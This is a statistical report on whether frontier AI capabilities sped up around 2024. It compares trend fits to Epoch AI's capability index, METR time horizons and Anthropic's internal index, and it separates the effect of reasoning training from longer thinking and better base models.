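Suppose scores rise by 8 points a year, jump by 3 points on 12 September 2024 and then rise by 15 points a year. If we extend the later line backwards, the 3-point gap between it and the earlier line shrinks by 15 − 8 = 7 points a year. The lines therefore meet 3/7 of a year, or about five months, before the jump, in April 2024.

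The scores show such a jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini was the next model to beat it, with 136.6 in September. When Epoch AI later drew separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher on the day o1-mini came out. By this report's calculation, the two lines cross in early February 2024. The December method would therefore produce an early breakpoint if reasoning models brought both a jump and faster improvement.

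The trend may already have changed before September. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set records in April, May and June 2024 without reasoning training, and the frontier gained 2.4 points in 72 days, a rate of about 12 points a year. The margins of error on those models' scores are large enough that this may be noise. If it isn't, developers had found another improvement, perhaps better training data or reinforcement learning on programming tasks in models that did not yet write out long reasoning.

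Faster progress in pre-training is a less likely explanation, at least at OpenAI. The company has published pre-training losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text before any further training, for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and about seven times as fast after that. Because the fit allows only one bend and the 2026 change is so large, it could miss a small change in 2024. But a change big enough to double the growth of the ECI should have been visible.

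### One misdated score

Gemini 1.5 Pro is an example of how a single entry can affect the test. The December 2025 data list the model once, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The September 2026 data list two versions, with scores of 127.2 for May and 132.7 for September, so the December test appears to have used the later version's ability with the earlier version's date.

The error falls at a sensitive point, just after the estimated breakpoint. In the December data, the record rises by 4 points in the eleven days between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the correct score and date, Gemini 1.5 Pro never holds the record. The May version scored lower than GPT-4o, and the September version came out twelve days after o1-mini, which scored higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces it in the list of record holders, with a score of 130.0 on 20 June 2024.

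Epoch AI has not published the effect of this change on the breakpoint. This report made that one substitution in the list of 17 records and repeated the search:

| Result | Original data | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 13 May 2024 |
| Rate before | 8.3 points a year | 8.2 points a year |
| Rate after | 15.5 points a year | 16.3 points a year |
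| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.98 times |
| AIC advantage of two lines | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The correction slightly strengthens the case for a bend and moves the breakpoint five weeks closer to the first reasoning models, though a four-month gap remains. The sum of squared errors hardly changes as the breakpoint moves from early April to mid-May, so the exact day is uncertain in both versions.

### The cross-check against METR's time horizons

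Finding the same bend in a different measure would be better evidence than fitting the same index again. Epoch AI applied its method to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, because the horizons grow exponentially. The breakpoint came in October 2024, a month after o1-preview's release, and the growth rate increased by 40%. For example, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every five.

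METR's earlier estimate of the speed-up was larger. Ho and colleagues report that METR saw a possible drop in the doubling time from seven months to four during 2024, which would make progress 1.75 times faster. Both measures indicate that progress sped up in 2024, but the size of the speed-up remains uncertain.

METR's figures also show the flat year. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and the best model before June 2024, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reached 8.6 minutes. In June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled the record to 18.7 minutes without reasoning training. o1-preview raised it to 22.2 minutes in September, but within six weeks the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a non-reasoning model, reached 29.6 minutes. The intervals are wide (9 to 34 minutes for the June model), so the order of these models is uncertain. Still, the recovery before September looks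 stronger on this measure than on the ECI.

The agreement between the two measures was some evidence of a bend when Ho and colleagues reported it, because their 38 benchmarks did not include METR's. Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons in the index, so a bend in both series would partly reflect the shared data. Even before that change, both measures covered many of the same models, so an unusually strong or weak release would affect both.

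### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic watches for accelerations in its models' capabilities with an internal version of the ECI, which it calls the AECI in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI and ECI scores directly because few models and tests connect that data to its own results.

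Anthropic takes each of its models at its best setting, keeps those that advanced its own frontier and fits two lines. Unlike Epoch AI, it doesn't search for the best date. It places the bend at each of the three models before the newest one and reports the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. The card gives a range of 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, lists the slopes from the card's chart:

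| Bend placed at | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 deserves little weight. Mythos Preview is the only new model after Opus 4.6, so a single score largely determines the later slope, and that score is imprecise because most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model. The other two ratios use slightly more data, and both are roughly 2. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and says it doesn't know whether later models will continue the steeper trend.

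These ratios are evidence about late 2025 and early 2026, not 2024. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research rather than AI assistance, but it withholds the details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

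For 2024, the most useful AECI figures come from a post by Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pre-training loss as a measure of progress and points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives scores for seven models from the period. They can be set beside the public index of September 2026:

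| Model | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version for the ECI) | 127 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 133 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 141.8 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 149 | 147.1 |

Despite Anthropic's warning, the two indexes' scores differ by less than 2 points for every model. The rise from GPT-4o to o1 is 15.5 points on the internal index and 13.9 on the public one. This suggests that the jump in late 2024 does not depend on Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks, although the check is only partly independent because the AECI includes Epoch AI's results for other companies' models. GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, so better pre-training cannot explain much of the difference between them.

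### Whose trend bent

A frontier made up of every company's records can bend because one company speeds up or because a faster one takes the lead. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's models. By this account, Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but a similar doubling in late 2025, which may be because large-scale reasoning training came later there.

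The September 2026 table broadly supports the difference in timing. These rates are this report's calculation from the first and last scores in each period:

| Developer | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (March 2023 to August 2024) | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro (September 2024 to April 2026) | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (February to October 2024) | 12.0 |
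| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (October 2024 to November 2025) | 14.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (November 2025 to June 2026) | 23.2 |

OpenAI's rate of improvement changed abruptly with its first reasoning models, while Anthropic's barely changed when it released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. A rate calculated from two models' scores is sensitive to errors in either one, and OpenAI's early rate is so low partly because it starts from GPT-4, an unusually strong model for its time.

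This difference may also explain part of the bend that the December test dates to April 2024. By June, OpenAI's best score had hardly moved for a year, and Anthropic had taken the lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improving at a pace it kept up through most of 2025. OpenAI itself accelerated in September 2024, with o1.

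## Comparing separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models

The joined lines in Epoch AI's December 2025 test had to meet at the breakpoint, so they could not show a sudden jump in scores. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI removed that restriction by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It then tested whether these two lines predicted later releases better than seven other curves.

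### The eight candidates

In these formulas, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first model in the data, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | Pattern of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | A steady rate in each group, with any starting level |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet | At most one bend, included only if BIC favours it |
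| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The yearly gain grows by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The yearly gain grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | The yearly gain grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Scores become infinite at the date t₀ |

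Epoch AI fitted all eight to four capability measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, and two indices it built, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML. The time horizons are again on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line on that measure already means exponential growth.

### How the cross-validation works

A flexible curve can follow past scores closely and still predict badly, because it also follows their random errors. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve on releases it had held back from the fit, a method called expanding-window cross-validation:

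1. Fit every curve to the earliest releases only. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024.
2. Use each fitted curve to predict the releases of the next six months. Square the errors, average them and take the square root, which gives the root mean square error.
3. Add one more release to the data and repeat both steps.
4. Average each curve's errors over all the windows. The curve with the lowest average wins.

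Epoch AI also measured errors on the next release alone and over 3, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main horizon in advance, so it could not pick a horizon to favour a particular curve.

A small version of the test uses the scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. Eleven models set an overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 through GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line fitted to all eleven rises by 12.4 points a year, while a line fitted to only the six reasoning models rises by 14.0. Four more models, all reasoning models, set records in the following six months, so if the trends are split, only the reasoning line is used to predict their scores.

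| Release | Actual score | Predicted by one line | Predicted by the reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |
| Root mean square error | | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The window then expands to include GPT-5 Pro, and the next six months run from Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro. The errors are 2.4 points for the single line and 1.1 for the reasoning line. Averaged over both windows, the errors are 2.1 points for the single line and 1.2 for the reasoning line.

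Both the example and Epoch AI's test are easier than real forecasting because they take every score from a single version of the index, which Epoch AI fitted with later results included. A forecaster in August 2025 would have had slightly different scores. The earliest ECI windows also end before the first reasoning model came out, so they cannot test a trend line for reasoning models.

### What the April comparison found

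Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best on three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index), while a single straight line performed best on WeirdML. On those three measures, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

The best-fitting curve won only narrowly. Epoch AI tested the ranking's stability by leaving out one release at a time, or one block of days in the daily series. If another curve beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counted it among the best-performing fits. Several accelerating curves qualified on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. It describes the procedure as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

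Curves that are hard to tell apart on past data can give very different forecasts. For this report, we fitted a quadratic to the 18 models that set an overall record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. On the day of Fable 5's release in June 2026, the quadratic is at 164.3 and the reasoning line is at 162.0. By 1 January 2028, they reach 203 and 184. The quadratic fits the past worse, with a sum of squared errors of 89, compared with 19 for two separate lines through the same 18 scores.

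### The September 2026 update

Epoch AI repeated the two-line fit with scores from 1 September 2026, counting records separately within each group.

| | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | 13 | 10 |
| First and last | o1-mini (Sept 2024), Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | GPT-4 (Mar 2023), GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) |
| Points a year | 14.2 | 6.4 |
| 90% interval from the scatter | 13.1 to 15.3 | 4.2 to 8.6 |
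| Typical distance from the line | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |

The intervals in the table were calculated for this report from the scatter of the published scores around each line. Epoch AI instead refits the lines to 500 resampled versions of the index and takes the middle 90% of the slopes. That method captures errors in the scores, which the scatter reflects only indirectly.

The two ranges in the table are well apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance scatter. The ratio between them is less certain. Its central value is 2.2, but dividing the low end of the higher range by the high end of the lower range gives 1.5, and dividing the high end of the higher range by the low end of the lower range gives 3.6.

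### Separating the jump from the slope

The fitted lines show both a one-time increase in scores and a faster yearly rate of improvement for reasoning models. The two lines would be parallel if there were only a one-time increase, and would start together and spread apart if only the rate had changed.

| Date | Non-reasoning line | Reasoning line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 |
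| 27 February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 |

The gap on the first date, 4.7 points, is the level shift. The gap then grows by 7.8 points a year, the difference between the slopes (14.2 − 6.4). Over the 0.46 years between the two dates, it grows by 3.6 points, to 8.3.

The jump of 4.7 points would have taken about nine months at the old rate. The scatter around the two lines gives the jump a 90% interval of roughly 3 to 6.4 points. By late April 2025, a little over seven months after o1-mini, the steeper slope had added as much as the jump.

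Allowing a jump between the lines also lowers the estimated later rate, from 15.8 points a year when the lines are joined to 14.2, because the later slope no longer has to account for the higher level at which reasoning models started.

The same trade-off affects Anthropic's internal index. METR's October 2026 assessment estimated that progress on the index had recently sped up about twofold. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview. With that jump, a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the scores well. The ratio was 1.69 if the slope changed ten weeks after the jump. The margins of error are so large that dprkay thinks the pattern could also be noise.

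For the public index, the evidence for the jump is more direct than the evidence for the slope. Both kinds of model were setting records in their own groups between September 2024 and February 2025, so the jump comes from comparing models released at about the same time. But only two of the 13 reasoning records, o1-mini and o1, fall in that period, and the other 11 came after the non-reasoning line had ended. Anything that sped up general AI progress from March 2025 onwards, such as more computing power or better data, would therefore steepen the reasoning line.

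### How the labels affect the lines

Epoch AI labels models mostly by date. Apart from the seven early reasoning models, every model up to and including GPT-4.5 counts as non-reasoning, and every later one as reasoning. The rule therefore mislabels GPT-4.1, an ordinary chat model from April 2025, and Llama 4 Maverick as reasoning models.

These errors don't change the reasoning line because it is fitted only to record scores. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 when the reasoning record was 144.6, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, so neither model affects the fit, however it is labeled.

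The labels matter more for the non-reasoning line, which might have continued past February 2025 under a stricter labeling rule. Grok 3 (139.1, April 2025) and Kimi K2 (140.6, July 2025) would extend the line if an analyst counted both as non-reasoning models. GPT-4.1 would not, because it scored 0.1 points less than GPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to classify because it is a hybrid.

The next table gives this report's calculations of how several such choices change the non-reasoning line. The reasoning line stays at 14.2 points a year in every case.

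| Models on the non-reasoning line | Points a year | Ratio to the reasoning rate | Jump on 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ten | 6.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Grok 3 and Kimi K2 added | 7.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted as non-reasoning | 7.3 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Only the five that beat every earlier model of either kind | 2.3 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4 left out | 10.8 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

Relabelling has a modest effect, but leaving out GPT-4 has a much larger one, raising the non-reasoning slope to 10.8 points a year. GPT-4 strongly affects the slope because it came out almost a year before the next record-setting model. The other nine models lie almost exactly on a straight line, at a typical distance of only half a point. Removing any one of those nine instead gives a slope between 5.8 and 6.4 points a year. The reasoning slope stays between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year whichever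 single model is removed.

GPT-4 is worth keeping because it was the best model for most of a year, and a long-run average should include slow periods as well as fast ones. Adding GPT-3.5, which had 118.6 points in the December 2025 data, doesn't raise the rate either, giving about 5.9 points a year. Six points a year is therefore a fair average for the whole period before reasoning models took over, but it poorly describes non-reasoning models in their last year at the frontier, when they were improving at about three-quarters of the later rate for reasoning models.

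METR's time horizons show something similar. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates the start of the faster trend to February or March 2024 and cites several models without built-in reasoning that lie on it as evidence that reasoning isn't the full explanation. The non-reasoning line also rose quickly in its final year, which supports that objection, although developers may have been catching up with GPT-4.

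The jump is more robust than the ratio of the slopes. It is between 4 and 5 points in four of the five rows. It is larger in the other row because the non-reasoning trend line there ends with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and so excludes later gains by non-reasoning models.

The two groups also come from a different mix of companies. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning records but only four of the ten non-reasoning ones, and Anthropic and Google each made three of the other six. Part of the gap between the lines may therefore reflect differences between OpenAI and its competitors, as nostalgebraist's argument about the 2024 bend implies.

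### Why the old line is not a forecast of a world without reasoning models

The gap between the reasoning line and an extension of the non-reasoning line is an unreliable estimate of reasoning's contribution, because it depends on which models are included in the fit. On 9 June 2026, the reasoning line is at 162.0 and the extended non-reasoning line is at 143.7, a gap of 18 points. Leaving GPT-4 out of the non-reasoning fit raises the extended line to 151.1 and reduces the gap to 11 points.

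Neither number measures what reasoning training added. The non-reasoning line ends in February 2025 because developers moved their best staff, data and computing power to reasoning models, and nobody knows what they would have achieved by using those resources on non-reasoning models. They might have kept up the final year's pace of 10.8 points a year, found a different technique, or slowed down if larger pre-training runs had brought smaller gains.

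The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Some non-reasoning models that set records after September 2024 may have benefited from their developers' reasoning research, for example by training on data that a reasoning model generated. If so, the last part of the non-reasoning trend line is too high to represent progress without reasoning.

### Checking the trend against later releases

In mid-August 2026, the reasoning trend stood at 164.5. The best released model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 162.5, which was 2 points below the trend but within the 90% prediction interval of 161.2 to 169.9.

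This shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown. The line is fitted to record scores on the days they were set, and Epoch AI's interval applies to the next record-setting model. Between releases, the record stays flat while the line keeps rising by more than a point a month. Fable 5 was half a point above the line on its release date and fell below it only because two months passed without a new record.

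A fairer check is to compare each new record with the trend on the day the model was released. GPT-6 Astra appears twice because Epoch AI's score for it changed. The values for 9 November are interpolated from Epoch AI's weekly figures.

| Model and date of score | Release | Score | Trend | 90% prediction interval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, first score | 3 Sept 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | +0.7 |
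| GPT-6 Astra, November score | 3 Sept 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | +3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November score | 9 Nov 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | +6.1 |

GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on trend by the first score, which Lee reported. Fable 5.2's score of 174, which Epoch AI published two days after the model's release, is at the very top of the interval. The trend line reaches 174 in mid-April 2027, about five months after Fable 5.2's release.

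Some of that lead probably comes from changes in the index. If they raised Fable 5.2's score as much as Astra's, Fable 5.2 is about 3 points above trend and well inside the interval.

In the November scores, Fable 5.2 leads Astra, released 67 days earlier, by 5 points, while the trend predicts a gain of 2.6 points over that time. The frontier therefore moved about twice as fast as the trend between those releases, but two scores give only a noisy estimate of a rate. Fable 5.1, Astra and Fable 5.2 have all set records since Epoch AI fitted the trend line. Even if the trend is correct, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of three records would land above its upper limit.

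There is other evidence besides Fable 5.2 that a constant 14 points a year may be too low. A reasoning line fitted only to records from 2024 and 2025 rises by 13.1 points a year. It predicts the first record of 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, almost perfectly, but its predictions for the next three are too low by 1.3, 2.7 and 1.8 points. These misses are within the scores' margins of error, although all three are in the same direction.

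The quadratic, which was 1.8 points too high for Fable 5 in June, gives 169.3 for Astra's release date and 173.5 for Fable 5.2's, both within half a point of the November scores. But the reasoning line was much closer to Astra's first score of 166. Which curve fits better therefore depends on the version of the index, and settling the question will require refitting the whole history under the new method.

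A change of leader could also explain the high score without any new industry-wide acceleration. As nostalgebraist points out, Anthropic's speed-up came later than OpenAI's and started from a higher rate of improvement. Anthropic's models now lead. If this explanation is right, the line fitted mostly to OpenAI's models is too shallow for Anthropic's, and the frontier would follow a steeper line for as long as Anthropic stayed ahead.

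## Separating reasoning training from longer thinking and other changes

The reasoning trend line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line and rises more than twice as fast. Reasoning training is the obvious explanation, but developers changed several other things during 2024 and 2025, and any of them could have raised scores:

- Models used more test-time compute, with o1 writing eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o.
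- Developers increased the amount of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, almost certainly counting only the reasoning stage.
- Some developers improved their base models, the pre-trained models from which they build everything else.
- Training data improved, partly because older reasoning models could write worked solutions for newer models to learn from.

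Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of reasoning mainly by comparing models that are otherwise alike, or by estimating how much extra pre-training would have produced the same gain.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is a reasoning model and the non-reasoning model closest to it in origin. If both come from the same base model, pre-training cannot explain the difference between their scores.

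The table compares six pairs using Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026. The differences and their 90% intervals are this report's calculations, and the intervals assume that the errors in the two scores are independent. The last column subtracts the progress that non-reasoning models would have made between the two release dates at their average rate of 6.4 points a year.

| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Days apart | ECI difference (90% interval) | Difference minus expected progress |
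|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 0 | +5.7 (2 to 9) | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | +6.6 (3 to 11) | +6.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 125 | +7.5 (3 to 12) | +5.3 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 117 | +5.5 (2 to 9) | +3.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 41 | +1.0 (−6 to 8) | +0.3 |
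| GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | o1 | 27 | +13.3 (10 to 17) | +12.8 |

The Qwen pair is the closest match because Alibaba released both models on the same day and they have the same number of parameters. But the Instruct model probably benefited from Alibaba's work on reasoning. It scored 139.0, almost the same as the April 2025 version of Qwen3-235B (139.6), which could think before answering. The pair's 5.7-point difference may therefore understate what reasoning added.

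The comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 has a similar problem. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, but Epoch AI points out that V3 had already been trained on outputs from an earlier version of R1, so the gap between their scores understates the effect of reasoning training. The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1 was trained on written examples too.

Anthropic has described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the Claude pair shares a base model. The pre-training losses in Kaplan's December 2026 post are better evidence. According to oaoage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, so better pre-training explains little of the gain. Four months of other post-training improvements could still explain part of it, and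 the same is true of the Kimi pair.

The Gemini pair says almost nothing either way, because the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash is so imprecise.

OpenAI's pair shows by far the largest gain. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model. If so, the two models in the pair are closely matched, and OpenAI gained about twice as much from reasoning as the other developers did, possibly because GPT-4o was a weak starting point. It scored almost 5 points below the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also lacked o1-style reasoning training.

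The median of the six adjusted differences is 5.5 points, close to the 4.7-point jump between the trend lines. The pairs support the view that reasoning models brought a one-off gain of around 5 points, and that the jump didn't come merely from a change in which companies led.

### What the pairs leave mixed together

Matched pairs still combine the effects of extra training and extra thinking, because the ECI uses each model's best setting. For example, Ho and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, so its 7.5-point gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet includes both effects.

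Hybrid models allow a cleaner test of longer thinking, because users can turn thinking on and off without changing the model. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use at the end of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with thinking and 41 without, so longer thinking alone added about 9 points. The index and the ECI use different scales, so these 9 points can't be subtracted from the 7.5.

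The effect is also large in recent models. GPT-6 Astra scores 14 points higher on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index at max effort than at low effort, and it does some reasoning even at low effort. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI designed for quick answers, scored 143.6, about 15 points below GPT-5.5. That comparison is less controlled, since the two models may differ in more than thinking time.

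### Checking the base models

Pre-training loss is a direct check on whether base models improved. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over a large text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

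OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's loss figures in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. Loss is useful here because a chain of thought does not lower it (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). The table shows the losses reported by overfeed.news and oaoage alongside the ECI scores.

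| Model | Pre-training loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o (Nov 2024 version for the ECI) | about 0.904 | 129.4 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137.6 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the ECI rose by almost 18 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 instead improved through pre-training. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct next token from 40.5% to 41.6%. Its ECI was 8.3 points above GPT-4o's but 9.4 points below o3's. Pre-training still worked, but OpenAI gained more from reasoning over these months.

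The figures also help explain why OpenAI's ECI scores hardly rose in the year after GPT-4. Its base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The same approach applies to the slope of the reasoning line. The score of OpenAI's best standard model rose from 142.7 with o1 to 150 with GPT-5 in under eight months. That is a rate of 11.5 points a year, about four-fifths of the reasoning trend's 14.2. If SemiAnalysis is right about the shared base model, the gain came from more reinforcement learning, better post-training data and longer thinking, with no contribution from pre-training.

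This explanation fits 2025 better than 2026. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pre-training sped up in February 2026, and SemiAnalysis says the company had fixed its earlier pre-training problems. SemiAnalysis also says that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained from larger pre-training runs all along. Raschka likewise argues that pre-training kept improving but attracted less attention. The 2026 part of the reasoning line therefore reflects better base models as well as reasoning, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed.

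### Compute-equivalent gain

The second method puts the benefit of reasoning in units of pre-training compute. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 means that developers would have needed ten times as much pre-training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. Epoch AI estimated it for early reasoning models in August 2025:

1. Choose one benchmark and one family of non-reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
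2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark score from pre-training compute.
3. Take the reasoning model's score and read off the compute at which the curve reaches it.
4. Divide that amount by the compute actually used for the non-reasoning counterpart.

Suppose a family of models scores 50% with a certain amount of compute and 75% with ten times as much. If the reasoning model scores 75% and its counterpart scores 50%, the gain from reasoning is equivalent to using 10 times as much compute. On the same curve, a score of 90% would mean a gain of 100 times, and 95% would mean about 480 times. Small errors in a high score can therefore change the estimated gain several-fold.

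On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI estimated o1's gain over GPT-4o at about 9. Across the GPT and Claude pairs and three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests), the central estimate was about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. Epoch AI thinks the gain on these benchmarks was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, the design nearly all language models use.

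Epoch AI calls several features of its own method "quite suspicious". It had few data points, some benchmark questions may have leaked into training data, and the pairings were partly guesses. For example, it matched o3 with GPT-4o but thought it very possible that o3 came from GPT-4.1. OpenAI's losses now suggest GPT-4o was a reasonable choice.

Another problem probably makes the estimates too low. Newer models in a family usually have better algorithms as well as more compute, but the curve is drawn as if all of their improvement came from compute. This makes the curve too steep, so it underestimates the extra compute needed to reach the reasoning model's score.

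The estimates also apply to single benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. The ECI offers a broader version of the calculation. Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k·ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is everything else, including better algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. At that value, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 raw capability units, or about 9 ECI points.

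In their data, o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 0.25 units above its predecessor. By this report's calculation, these gains are equivalent to 21-fold and 4.4-fold increases in compute. Values of k from the three Llama generations range from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives a 13- to 70-fold increase for o1 and a 3.5- to 8-fold increase for Claude. Both results are within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100, but they suggest a large difference between developers that a single figure of 10 does not show.

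### How much comes from longer thinking

Epoch AI also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to divide the gain between reasoning training and test-time compute. It attributed the model's improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reasoning training when extended thinking was off, and the further improvement with extended thinking on to test-time compute. The two parts were roughly equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if a tenfold gain is split evenly, each part contributes a factor of about 3.2.

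Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking still writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This weakens Epoch AI's split, which counts any benefit from those extra tokens as a benefit of training.

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used the same data to correct for this. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and they lay close to a straight line. He extended the line back to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. The gap between the line at that point and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the benefit of training when both models write the same amount, and the rest of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement comes from writing more.

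| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from writing more | Share from writing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 percentage points | 28 percentage points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 percentage points | 15 percentage points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 percentage points | 45 percentage points | 92% |

The difference matters because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, while longer answers add to the cost of every question. On MATH, the top score took up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord argues that if most of the gain comes from longer answers, progress since 2024 has been more expensive to use than earlier progress, and companies can't spread that cost over more customers.

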